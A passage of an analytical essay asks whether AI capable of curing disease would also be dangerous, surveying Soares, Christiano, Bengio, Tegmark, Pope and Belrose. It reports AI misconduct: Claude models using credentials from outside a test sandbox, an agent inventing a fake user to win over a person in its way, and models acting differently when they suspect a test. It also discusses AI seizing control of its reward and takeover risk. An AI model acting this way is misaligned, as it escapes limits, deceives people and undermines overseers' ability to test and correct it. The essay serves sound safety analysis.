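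Soares concludes that an oracle asked for a hard enough plan might be useless, because it finds none or runs out of memory and time. It might return a plan that includes running a second AI to make decisions during the project, and people would then have to make sure the second AI is safe. Or it might request each result and recommend one step at a time, perhaps for reasons nobody can follow. In that case it is steering the project, and Soares thinks that calling it an "oracle" only makes people feel better about it.

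He later granted that a plan can be compressed to some degree without containing a full reasoner. The laboratory's scientists could also make the decisions, as they do now. But then the work could go only as fast as people think, and Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in a decade depends on AI doing much of the thinking.

A commenter on Soares's 2023 essay asked why people couldn't just ask the AI again after each result. An AI could recommend 20 experiments in a row without caring whether the twentieth ever happens, if it is disposed only to give a good answer each time. This seems right, and it shows that Soares's definition of wanting is ambiguous about whether it applies to the AI or to the whole group doing the research. The laboratory, its scientists and the AI together keep returning to the same target, so together they want the treatment in the behaviorist sense. The same would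 be true of a laboratory with no AI, so the safety question is whether the AI brings a goal of its own.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, made this objection in 2023, writing that an AI may be good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. One can test this by asking the same AI about Y. If it answers just as well, the goal came from the question, not from the AI. Similarly, a good travel agent can get one customer to Lisbon and the next to Oslo without wanting to go to either.

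Christiano pointed out that language models could already suggest ways around obstacles, so in a weak sense they already wanted things. But users could change what a model wanted in that sense by typing a different request. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can't control or reliably test for. He accused Soares of switching between the two meanings. The link between long tasks and wanting is nearly true by definition if wanting is meant in the weak sense. A link to the stronger kind would be alarming, but Soares hadn't shown one.

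Christiano also thought that the evidence was increasingly against Soares's view, since AI was managing longer and longer tasks and still showed few goals of its own. He asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it began to pursue goals of its own, and suspected that Soares would still be making the argument after AI had made research ten times faster. Another participant said that Soares had answered a similar challenge by proposing to train an AI only on text from before 1990 and see whether it came up with today's subtler ideas about what goals to give a superintelligence. Soares had called this only a tangential test.

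A defender of Soares replied that wants people can see and change are still wants, and that the essay claimed only that wants accompany skill at long tasks. Whether people will still be able to see and change them once AI surpasses human experts is a separate question. This defense is fair, but the defender concedes most of what an optimist needs. If people can read an AI's goals and replace them at will, they have little reason to fear that it will treat them as an obstacle.

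Christiano still expected trouble from *reward*, the score that a training process uses to strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. He wrote that an AI earning high reward in a wide range of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that went along with reward during training. He thought this tendency would grow as AI became more competent at tasks of any kind, not just long projects.

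### Rewarding one step at a time

If reward gives an AI its goals, its makers may be able to choose a safer kind of reward. Someone in the same discussion imagined training an AI for six-month projects. A person reviews what the AI did in a single hour and rates how good those actions look for the project, without waiting to see how it turns out. The AI would then have a reason to do what the reviewer approves of and much less reason to care how the project ends, so it would have little to gain from resisting a shutdown that would stop it from finishing.

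The proposal would also supply training data faster. A six-month project at 40 hours a week yields about 1,040 hourly ratings but only one final result. For a treatment meant to slow aging, final results might take decades to arrive, so nobody could train an AI on many of them.

The weakness is that the AI can learn only what its reviewers recognize as good. A reviewer in 1995 might well have rated an hour spent on the mechanism behind CRISPR low, because nobody yet knew it could edit genes. The person who made the proposal accepted that the actions people rate highest would often not be the best ones for reaching the goal, and was unsure how much this would reduce performance.

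Michael Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, is more pessimistic about how much capability safety would sacrifice. He argues that training an AI to maximize its long-term reward gives it an incentive to take complete control of that reward, which would mean blocking human control, if it is confident of succeeding. Training the AI to imitate people or to consider only the near future would remove the incentive. But Cohen thinks these remedies unavoidably make the system less capable, so countries would have to agree to use them, or developers who skipped them would get ahead. If he is right, companies in a hurry to cure cancer will be tempted to abandon the safest way to train a research AI.

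### Where on the ladder danger begins

The 2022 discussion began with a post arguing that most plans likely to cure cancer involve gathering resources and power. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently debated the same subject with Yudkowsky, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list, with cancer left in its place, ran:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
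- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

Programs already beat grandmasters without gathering power, so the post's argument fails for chess. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it worked for the galaxy. The argument has the same form in every case, so its form alone can't explain why it would start to work at cancer rather than two steps later.

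One answer is that curing cancer takes a lot of initiative. Ngo replied that this may be true only of humans. Evolution made people good at getting things done and rather bad at abstract thought, which is why a computer can beat them at chess so easily. An AI might have the opposite strengths. He hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, though he accepted that sufficiently general systems would eventually be able to do both.

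Another commenter guessed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves extensive interaction with the world, so it probably requires a dangerous system. Someone else objected that a simple program might make a billion dollars by trading stocks. But they agreed that a company with a real product and competitors was different, because an AI that can outwit competitors is close to realizing that it can outwit people in general.

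Cancer is hard to classify by this standard. A researcher can ask a computer which molecule will fit a given protein, and that question is nearly as isolated as chess. But running the whole search for a cure means dealing with suppliers, hospitals, regulators and sick people. Nobody in the discussion gave a reason why danger should begin at one exact level of difficulty, and Ngo asked why it shouldn't begin with tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard.

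### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has since helped solve the third problem on the list. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement and explains that he wrote the proof in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long and that two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and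 he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

The proof confirms the guess that AI could do this without catastrophe. It also supports Ngo's broader point that how hard a problem seems to humans is a poor guide to how dangerous a machine that can solve it is. Mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for more than 160 years, and AI solved it before curing cancer.

But the commenter had expected a safe system to solve the problem, and the proof shows only that the problem was isolated. A chess program can't do anything except play chess, because its makers gave it only chess moves. Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and operate computers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, a member of staff told an unreleased version to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved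 a related result. The hypothesis implies that certain points, the zeros of a function that Riemann studied, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had already proved that at least a certain fraction of them do, and Claude proved it for a larger fraction. The same model could have worked on a less isolated problem if someone had asked it to.

In mathematics, people also don't have to trust the AI. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody understands the proof yet, but people can use Lean to confirm that it is correct without understanding it or knowing anything about Claude's goals. No program can check a cancer treatment that way, so doctors have to give it to patients and wait. A trial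 can show whether the treatment works, but not what else the AI was doing while it ran the laboratory.

The proof therefore helps the optimist to the extent that medicine resembles mathematics. If Amodei is right that biology is held back mainly by a lack of insight, some of the hardest work may be seeing what others have missed, which an AI could do by answering questions. But he also expects the AI to direct experiments and invent instruments, and the Riemann hypothesis is a poor example of that work.

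### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened his three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

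He gave shorter-term figures in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, in which he spoke as a private citizen. If developers don't slow down, he sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and a chance of takeover in that year significantly above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then the chance of a takeover given superintelligence is more than:

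0.1 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3.

This is about five times what the optimist can allow. The comparison is rough because the cures might not require superintelligence and Christiano's figures cover only one year. But he and the optimist plainly disagree about how safe very strong AI would be.

Christiano's reason for worry is much the same as in 2023, though he may seem to have come around to Soares's view. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosts the lectures, warned that training rewards an AI for scoring well on a task, which is different from rewarding it for helping. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that invented a fake user during a safety test to win over a person who stood in its way. Three years earlier, he had written that competent systems would come to want reward or something close to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh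 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's picture remarkably close to what he might have said in 2016, apart from the dates.

Christiano's forecast has changed a great deal since 2023, when he told Patel there was a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one reason was a run of hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Christiano said this a few days before Alpöge's announcement. So the kind of work that seemed safest on Ngo's list has made Christiano more worried, because he takes these results as a sign of how fast AI is improving at everything else.

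Testing has also become harder. In 2023 Christiano said that the case for danger depended on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to test it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in one of the Toronto lectures that AI systems can now notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behavior. By his own standard, then, one reason to find his reply to Soares reassuring is now weaker. He told Patel that better grading would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

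Nobody knows whether training on reward produces an AI that wants reward. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* presents the argument that training will most strengthen the strategy of trying to get rewarded. It also notes that people and organizations don't usually come to want reward itself (drug addicts are perhaps the closest comparison), and that nobody can say what an AI that did would do when no reward was available. Training might instead produce an AI that wants one of the many things that tend to earn reward, which is closer to what Soares expects.

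Christiano's 2023 reply still gives optimists good reason to doubt that long research projects require an AI with its own goals, but much less reason to expect companies to build AI without such goals. A company that wants an AI to run a five-year search for a cancer drug will be tempted to reward it for results, and both Soares and Christiano would expect that AI to be dangerous if it were capable enough.

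## The view that narrow tools can deliver the cures

A company would avoid that temptation if people ran the drug search and used AI only for separate parts of it. Some people who fear AI agents are hopeful about medicine because they think the cures require a different kind of AI from the kind that could escape human control.

### AlphaFold

Their usual example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold compares the order of a protein's amino acids with that of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold uses many such clues to calculate where each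 atom should be and how reliable each part of the prediction is. By 2020 its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Google DeepMind has since helped publish more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without pursuing any goal in the world. During training, its score depended on how closely its predictions matched shapes that scientists had already measured, so nothing that happened outside the computer could raise the score. It stops once it returns a structure. If chemists use that structure to make a drug and the drug kills the mice it is tested on, AlphaFold doesn't look for another way to treat the disease.

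Patients have benefited only indirectly from AlphaFold so far. Researchers use the protein shapes it predicts to find places where a drug might attach, or to work out why a mutation causes disease. But a protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein would make anyone better, or what else a drug would do in the body. A few drugs that AI helped to design have reached trials in patients, but designing them took far more than a predicted structure. AlphaFold proves that a narrow tool can solve a famous scientific problem, but it is far from proof that a collection of such tools could end most disease.

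### Tool AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told an audience that what he calls tool AI could help cure diseases and create an inspiring future without artificial general intelligence (AGI). He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, 2024).

In a talk that Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarizes, Tegmark named three powers an AI can have: intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy. He thinks people can control AI that has one or two of these, while AI with all three could replace people. He holds that drug discovery does not need all three. AlphaFold has only intelligence in its domain. A self-driving car also has autonomy, but it lacks generality because it can only drive. A system that knew the whole of medicine and only answered questions would have intelligence and generality without autonomy.

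The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, has turned the idea into a policy proposal. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In the chapter "Engineering the future", Aguirre argues that people can still build many other forms of AI, so long as AI remains a human tool. He would use hard global limits to hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level. He expects such AI to be an enormous boon to medicine and research, though he concedes on the essay's website that it would still pose many risks. He would allow humanity to go further later if it wanted to and had strong guarantees of safety.

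Autonomy and generality come in degrees, so any line between tools and agents will be somewhat arbitrary. A program that picks the next molecule to test has a little autonomy, and one that also orders the ingredients has a little more. Restricting AI to tools also does little to prevent misuse, since the software that Urbina and Ekins repurposed to design poisons was a tool.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

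Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants a broad AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. People could ask it about anything, so it would not be a narrow tool.

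Bengio thinks that today's chatbots acquire human drives, such as self-preservation, because they learn by imitating human writing. The Scientist AI would therefore treat nearly every sentence as somebody's claim. "This compound slows aging" would become "a company claimed on its website that this compound slows aging". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs would count as facts. The system would have to find the best explanation of the claim, which might be that the compound works or that the company wants to sell it. A user could then ask whether the compound works, instead of what a person would say about it.

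Training would push the system toward the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. The training score would depend only on a fixed set of data, never on what happened after someone used an answer. AlphaFold's training had the same feature, but Bengio wants it in a system that can reason about everything, including people. A separate program would withhold any answer that the system itself predicted was too likely to cause harm.

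Bengio and his co-authors argue that such a system could design experiments without being an agent. Suppose two theories of why certain cells age, A and B, seem equally likely. If A is true, treated cells will recover in one experiment with a probability of 90%, and if B is true, with a probability of 10%. If they do recover, the probability of A becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

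In another experiment, the chance of recovery is 60% if A is true and 50% if it isn't, so a recovery would raise the probability of A only to about 55%. An ordinary program can compare these numbers and recommend the first experiment. The laboratory can run the program again after each result, so nobody needs the complete plan that Soares thought would be too big to write down.

In July 2026 Bengio's team published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to give such a system dangerous hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reason that serious harm would require many false assurances that all fit together. They prove, under stated assumptions, that:

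chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one training score, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. As a rough example, suppose a harmful plan must pass 20 safety checks, and a predictor with no aim would wrongly approve it at each check one time in ten. Then R is about 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Even if C were a million, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be only about 10⁻¹⁴.

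This illustration assumes that the 20 errors are independent. If a single misunderstanding could cause all of them, R might be close to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that the rarity they rely on can fail to hold if training barely penalizes the harmful errors. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. They say what relabeling the data must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it.

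Work on the system is at an early stage. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and that it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to check the actions of other AI systems. Medical research comes later, although LawZero (2025) named drug discovery as one use when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio, writes that critics, whom he does not name, doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter (Wiblin 2026).

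### Barak and Edelman on short-term goals

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that even if somebody builds an AI that makes its own long-term plans, its human opponents will have AI too. They say the contest to consider is between that AI and people who use AIs that have only short-term goals.

Barak and Edelman define a short-term goal as producing something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. The head of a company, by contrast, chooses a strategy that nobody can confidently assess until the company has carried it out. They think AI will be far better than people at short-term goals but only slightly better, if at all, at choosing strategy, because large social systems are chaotic. Beyond a certain distance into the future, small unknown differences make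 everyone's forecasts unreliable, and a cleverer forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A chess program can sacrifice its queen for an advantage many moves later because the rules don't change and there is only one opponent.

They support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. Yet the company heads earned 1.93 million kronor a year and the doctors 640,000. This is weak evidence that leadership depends less on cognitive ability than medicine does, because pay depends on much besides skill. The scores also come only from humans, so we can infer little from them about an AI far above the human range.

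If Barak and Edelman are right, an optimist loses little by leaving long-term decisions to people. Much of drug research fits their description of short-term work, since a chemist can test whether a molecule sticks to a protein without knowing the company's strategy. But choosing which protein to target is often a bet that takes ten years to settle. Their argument implies that AI will help least with such bets, which is a reason to expect less benefit from it as well as less danger. AI may help more with long-term bets in biology than in business, because cells don't change their behavior to outwit a competitor.

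One of their supporting points is now out of date. They noted that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI to earn a long-term reward, had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. AI companies now routinely use it to train general agents. This doesn't undermine the argument from chaos, which is about how much long plans are worth, not whether AI can make them.

### From target to approved drug

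Developing a drug usually begins with a *target*, often a protein that researchers think drives the disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals, then in a series of human trials. Regulators decide whether the results are good enough to approve the drug.

Narrow tools are best suited to the search for a drug molecule. They can predict how tightly a molecule will bind and whether it is likely to be toxic, and laboratories can check these predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that smaller models are outperforming larger ones in molecular biology. One of the smaller models, MSAPairformer, has 111 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, had more than a thousand times as many. Other narrow tools can read scans or find suitable patients for a trial.

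Choosing the target is harder to hand to a narrow tool. Suppose a company picks the right target 30% of the time and, when it does, finds a good enough molecule 40% of the time:

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Tools that made every molecule perfect would raise the success rate only from 12% to 30%. To do better, the company has to choose better targets, which means weighing evidence from genetics, animal experiments, patient records and past failures. A tool can rank genes by how strongly they are associated with a disease, but someone has to decide how much weight to give the ranking when mouse experiments contradict it. For aging, researchers also have to decide what to measure, because waiting for survival data could take 40 years.

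This work requires breadth, but not necessarily autonomy. A committee of scientists could do it with narrow tools or something like Bengio's Scientist AI. Working without an agent would mainly slow them down, and how much depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose people take a week to discuss each result and choose the next step, while an agent chooses almost at once. If each experiment takes 30 days, a round takes the people 37 days instead of 30, which is only about 23% longer. If a robot can finish each experiment in one day, a round takes them eight days instead of one.

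Tools can therefore deliver nearly as much as agents in the slow parts of medicine, such as long trials, but much less wherever experiments become fast. Amodei expects AI to invent faster ways of experimenting, and the faster experiments become, the more a company will gain by removing people from the process.

### The pressure to build agents

Some laboratories have already begun to remove them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it in an automated laboratory, study the result and start again. ARIA calls these only "early shoots". In computer science, a system called The AI Scientist goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed peer review for a conference workshop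 in 2025.

Biologists now use both AlphaFold and the newer systems that ARIA describes. AlphaFold has almost none of the traits in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. The newer systems have several, because they direct laboratories and work through many steps unaided, but they are far from surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) argued that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. Events since then mostly support this. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report on safety research priorities had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, found that companies released agents much faster in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. They also found that doubts about reliability and security are keeping some customers from adopting agents. A drug company that would be responsible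 for harm to patients has good reason to share those doubts, so medicine may keep using narrow tools for longer than other industries.

But a tool can be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could ask the Scientist AI how to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Nobody could do this with AlphaFold alone, because it only returns structures, but an agent can use AlphaFold as one of its tools.

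Bengio now plans to build an agent himself. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that after the guardrail he wants to make an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of guarantees. It would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which his nonprofit can't afford, so he hopes companies, governments or philanthropists will pay. His case for safety, which relied on the system having no goals to pursue, would then depend on keeping an agent honest.

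Tegmark and Aguirre don't claim that companies are choosing to build tools. Aguirre writes on Keep the Future Human that nearly everybody wants better tools, but that better tools are "not the trajectory we are actually on". After the break-in at Hugging Face, Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have their own goals and can pursue them in the world.

### Who expects the cures from tools

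Tegmark, Aguirre and Bengio argue that people could get most of the benefits of AI without dangerous agents. An optimist must also predict that people will do so, and that companies won't build powerful agents for other purposes, such as writing software or fighting wars. With the figures from the earlier example of two thresholds, the optimist can allow at most a 20% chance that anyone builds such agents.

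The two beliefs are therefore consistent for someone who expects tools to deliver the cures and has a reason to think that dangerous agents won't arrive. A ban like Aguirre's would be such a reason, if governments adopted it. The argument doesn't reconcile the beliefs for someone whose timetable for the cures depends on Amodei's country of geniuses, because those geniuses are agents.

Nobody seems to have counted how many optimists expect the cures from tools alone, and the optimists rarely specify this in public. Topol (2026) quotes several of the best known. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the end of disease may be within reach in the next decade or so, but his company is trying to build AGI as well as tools like AlphaFold. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts that AI will help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. In a clip that Center for Humane Technology played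 on its podcast, he said OpenAI was building "tools" for discovery, but it also builds agents. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, comes closest to describing a single task when he predicts models that diagnose better than most expert doctors, but he calls the aim "medical superintelligence".

Tegmark, Aguirre, Javorsky, Yudkowsky and Soares most clearly place their medical hopes in narrow AI tools. All of them warn against the race to superintelligence, so the charge of inconsistency was never aimed at them. Probably only a minority of the optimists it is aimed at expect the cures to come from tools alone.

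## The view that AI can be powerful and still do as it is told

Optimists who expect powerful agents to find the cures must concede that AI will be able to do harm, but they can argue that it won't want to, or that people will have trained it not to. On this view, danger depends on an AI's disposition, which need not get worse as the AI becomes more capable.

### Whether harm requires desire

Marc Andreessen gives the simplest argument for this view. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he writes that AI will let people take on challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a category error and writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you". He argues that evolution prepared living things to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and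 control.

But things can do harm without wanting anything, as viruses do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, replying to Andreessen in 2023, pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. An AI also doesn't have to be alive to want something in Soares's behaviorist sense.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, accuses Andreessen in posted notes on his essay of changing his account of AI to suit the argument. When Andreessen describes the benefits, he promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely compassionate", but when he discusses the dangers, he describes AI as only code. Andreessen could reasonably answer that the tutor would behave compassionately without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning an AI could behave like an enemy.

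Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. They conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct, and they think it can serve whatever goals people give it.

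The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. But an AI could be dangerous without that drive. People have taken much of the Asian elephant's habitat because they wanted farmland, not because they wanted to rule elephants. An AI trying to finish a job could likewise have reason to take what it needs and to avoid being switched off, as Russell argued. Zador and LeCun also assume that people can give an AI the goals they intend, which Soares and Christiano doubt.

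LeCun's confidence doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that machines would without question eventually match human intelligence in every domain. He named curing chronic diseases and cancers among his hopes for AI in science. He expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants, who may be smarter than their boss but still work on what the boss chooses.

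LeCun does sometimes point to AI's limits as a reason not to worry. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference he ruled out a country of geniuses in a data center next year, because he thinks language models offer no path to human-level intelligence. If cures for aging and disease need AI that capable, they would be delayed along with the danger. But LeCun doesn't contradict himself, because he isn't forecasting cures for next year.

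### Whether training makes AI obedient

According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun has also said that AI could reach human level within 5 to 10 years, probably through designs other than today's language models. He expects these systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

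AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are optimistic about the methods companies already use. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1%.

They start by comparing AI with children. Parents can't see inside a child's brain, and they have only crude tools such as praise, punishment and good examples, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can do much more, because they choose what the AI reads and can inspect and change every number inside it. They can also reset it and repeat an experiment, so it can't adapt to what they did last time.

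Training changes those numbers in small steps, each in a direction that improves the AI's score. Pope and Belrose argue that this would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network that maintain the plan could instead do something that earns a higher score. They also think human values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years. They expect an AI that learns morality early to want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful, and they expect each generation of AI to help people control the next.

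If they are right, the risk of extinction is well below the optimist's ceiling of about 6%. With an 80% chance of AI strong enough for the cures, a 1% overall chance of extinction means at most a 1.25% chance given such AI (0.01 / 0.8). Their 1% figure doesn't cover catastrophes short of extinction, though.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects, among other things, that people can see every number inside a language model without understanding the model. If an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why quite soon, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades. This is also a problem for LeCun's comparison with flying, unless the new designs turn out to be much easier to understand.

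Byrnes also points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, and the brain doesn't necessarily erase it. He suspects the brain learns more crudely than a language model does. If so, Pope and Belrose may be right about language models but wrong about an AI that learns more as a brain does. Such an AI would also keep changing as it worked, so last week's safety experiments might not apply to it. A defender could reply that developers of any artificial network can adjust its insides directly, which nobody can do to a brain.

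Byrnes's broadest objection is that people may not use a method of controlling AI even if it is easy. Someone who badly wants better solar cells, or wants to win a war, might decide that the best way is to build an AI that badly wants the same thing. He doesn't believe anyone can think carefully about all this and still put the chance of an AI takeover as low as 1%.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares expects AI to find it easy to predict what people want. But he fears it will care about things that match people's wishes only under the conditions of training, and that the match will fail as the conditions and the AI's abilities change. His example is again birth control. The comparison has a weakness, because natural selection couldn't retrain the first people to use birth control, whereas a company can retrain an AI that starts to misbehave, provided the company notices.

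An AI's bad behavior is easiest to notice when people can check its work. In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than a recent predecessor on verifiable tasks (METR, 2026). Searching for a drug involves many such tasks, but also decisions like whether to abandon a target after a disappointing trial, where it can take years to tell sound advice from merely persuasive advice. Developers who reward an AI for its advice on these decisions may be rewarding it for being persuasive. Good behavior on verifiable tasks is therefore only limited evidence of how an AI will behave when its advice is hard to check.

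### Whether a cure would be evidence of safety

An optimist can also argue that the cures would show that AI is safe. An AI that had cured cancer would have followed instructions through thousands of steps and saved lives, which an AI that ignored people's wishes would be unlikely to do.

This argument is partly right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new AI is reliable, a 30% chance that it is openly unreliable and a 10% chance that it behaves well only while people can check its work. Because people can check whether patients recover, suppose that the first and last of these would each deliver a cure 90% of the time, and the openly unreliable AI 10% of the time. The chance of a cure is:

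0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.66.

If the cure arrives, the chance that the AI is reliable rises from 60% to about 82% (0.54 / 0.66), and the chance that it behaves well only when people can check rises from 10% to about 14% (0.09 / 0.66). The cure makes open unreliability much less likely, but people can't use it to tell a reliable AI from one that behaves well only when they can check, because an AI with its own goals would also have good reason to do excellent medical research while people could still switch it off.

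The evidence would also come late, because by the time a cure has passed its trials, the AI that found it will have been running for years, along with whatever AI the companies have built since. An optimist forecasting safety today doesn't have this evidence, and counting on it in advance would be circular.

### Tests and incidents in 2026

Andreessen complained that people who fear AI had no testable hypothesis. They now have some, including the hypothesis that capable AI will sometimes break the limits its developers set. Several organizations tested this in 2026, in some cases by accident.

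Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is some of the best evidence for Pope and Belrose's view, because within months Anthropic had a more capable model that broke this limit about a thirteenth as often.

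However, the newer model also suspected more often that someone was testing it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity during safety audits, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the suspicion had shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

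A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and that it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios. All of its violations would then come from the other 57%, and the rate among those would be:

0.031 / 0.57 ≈ 5.4%.

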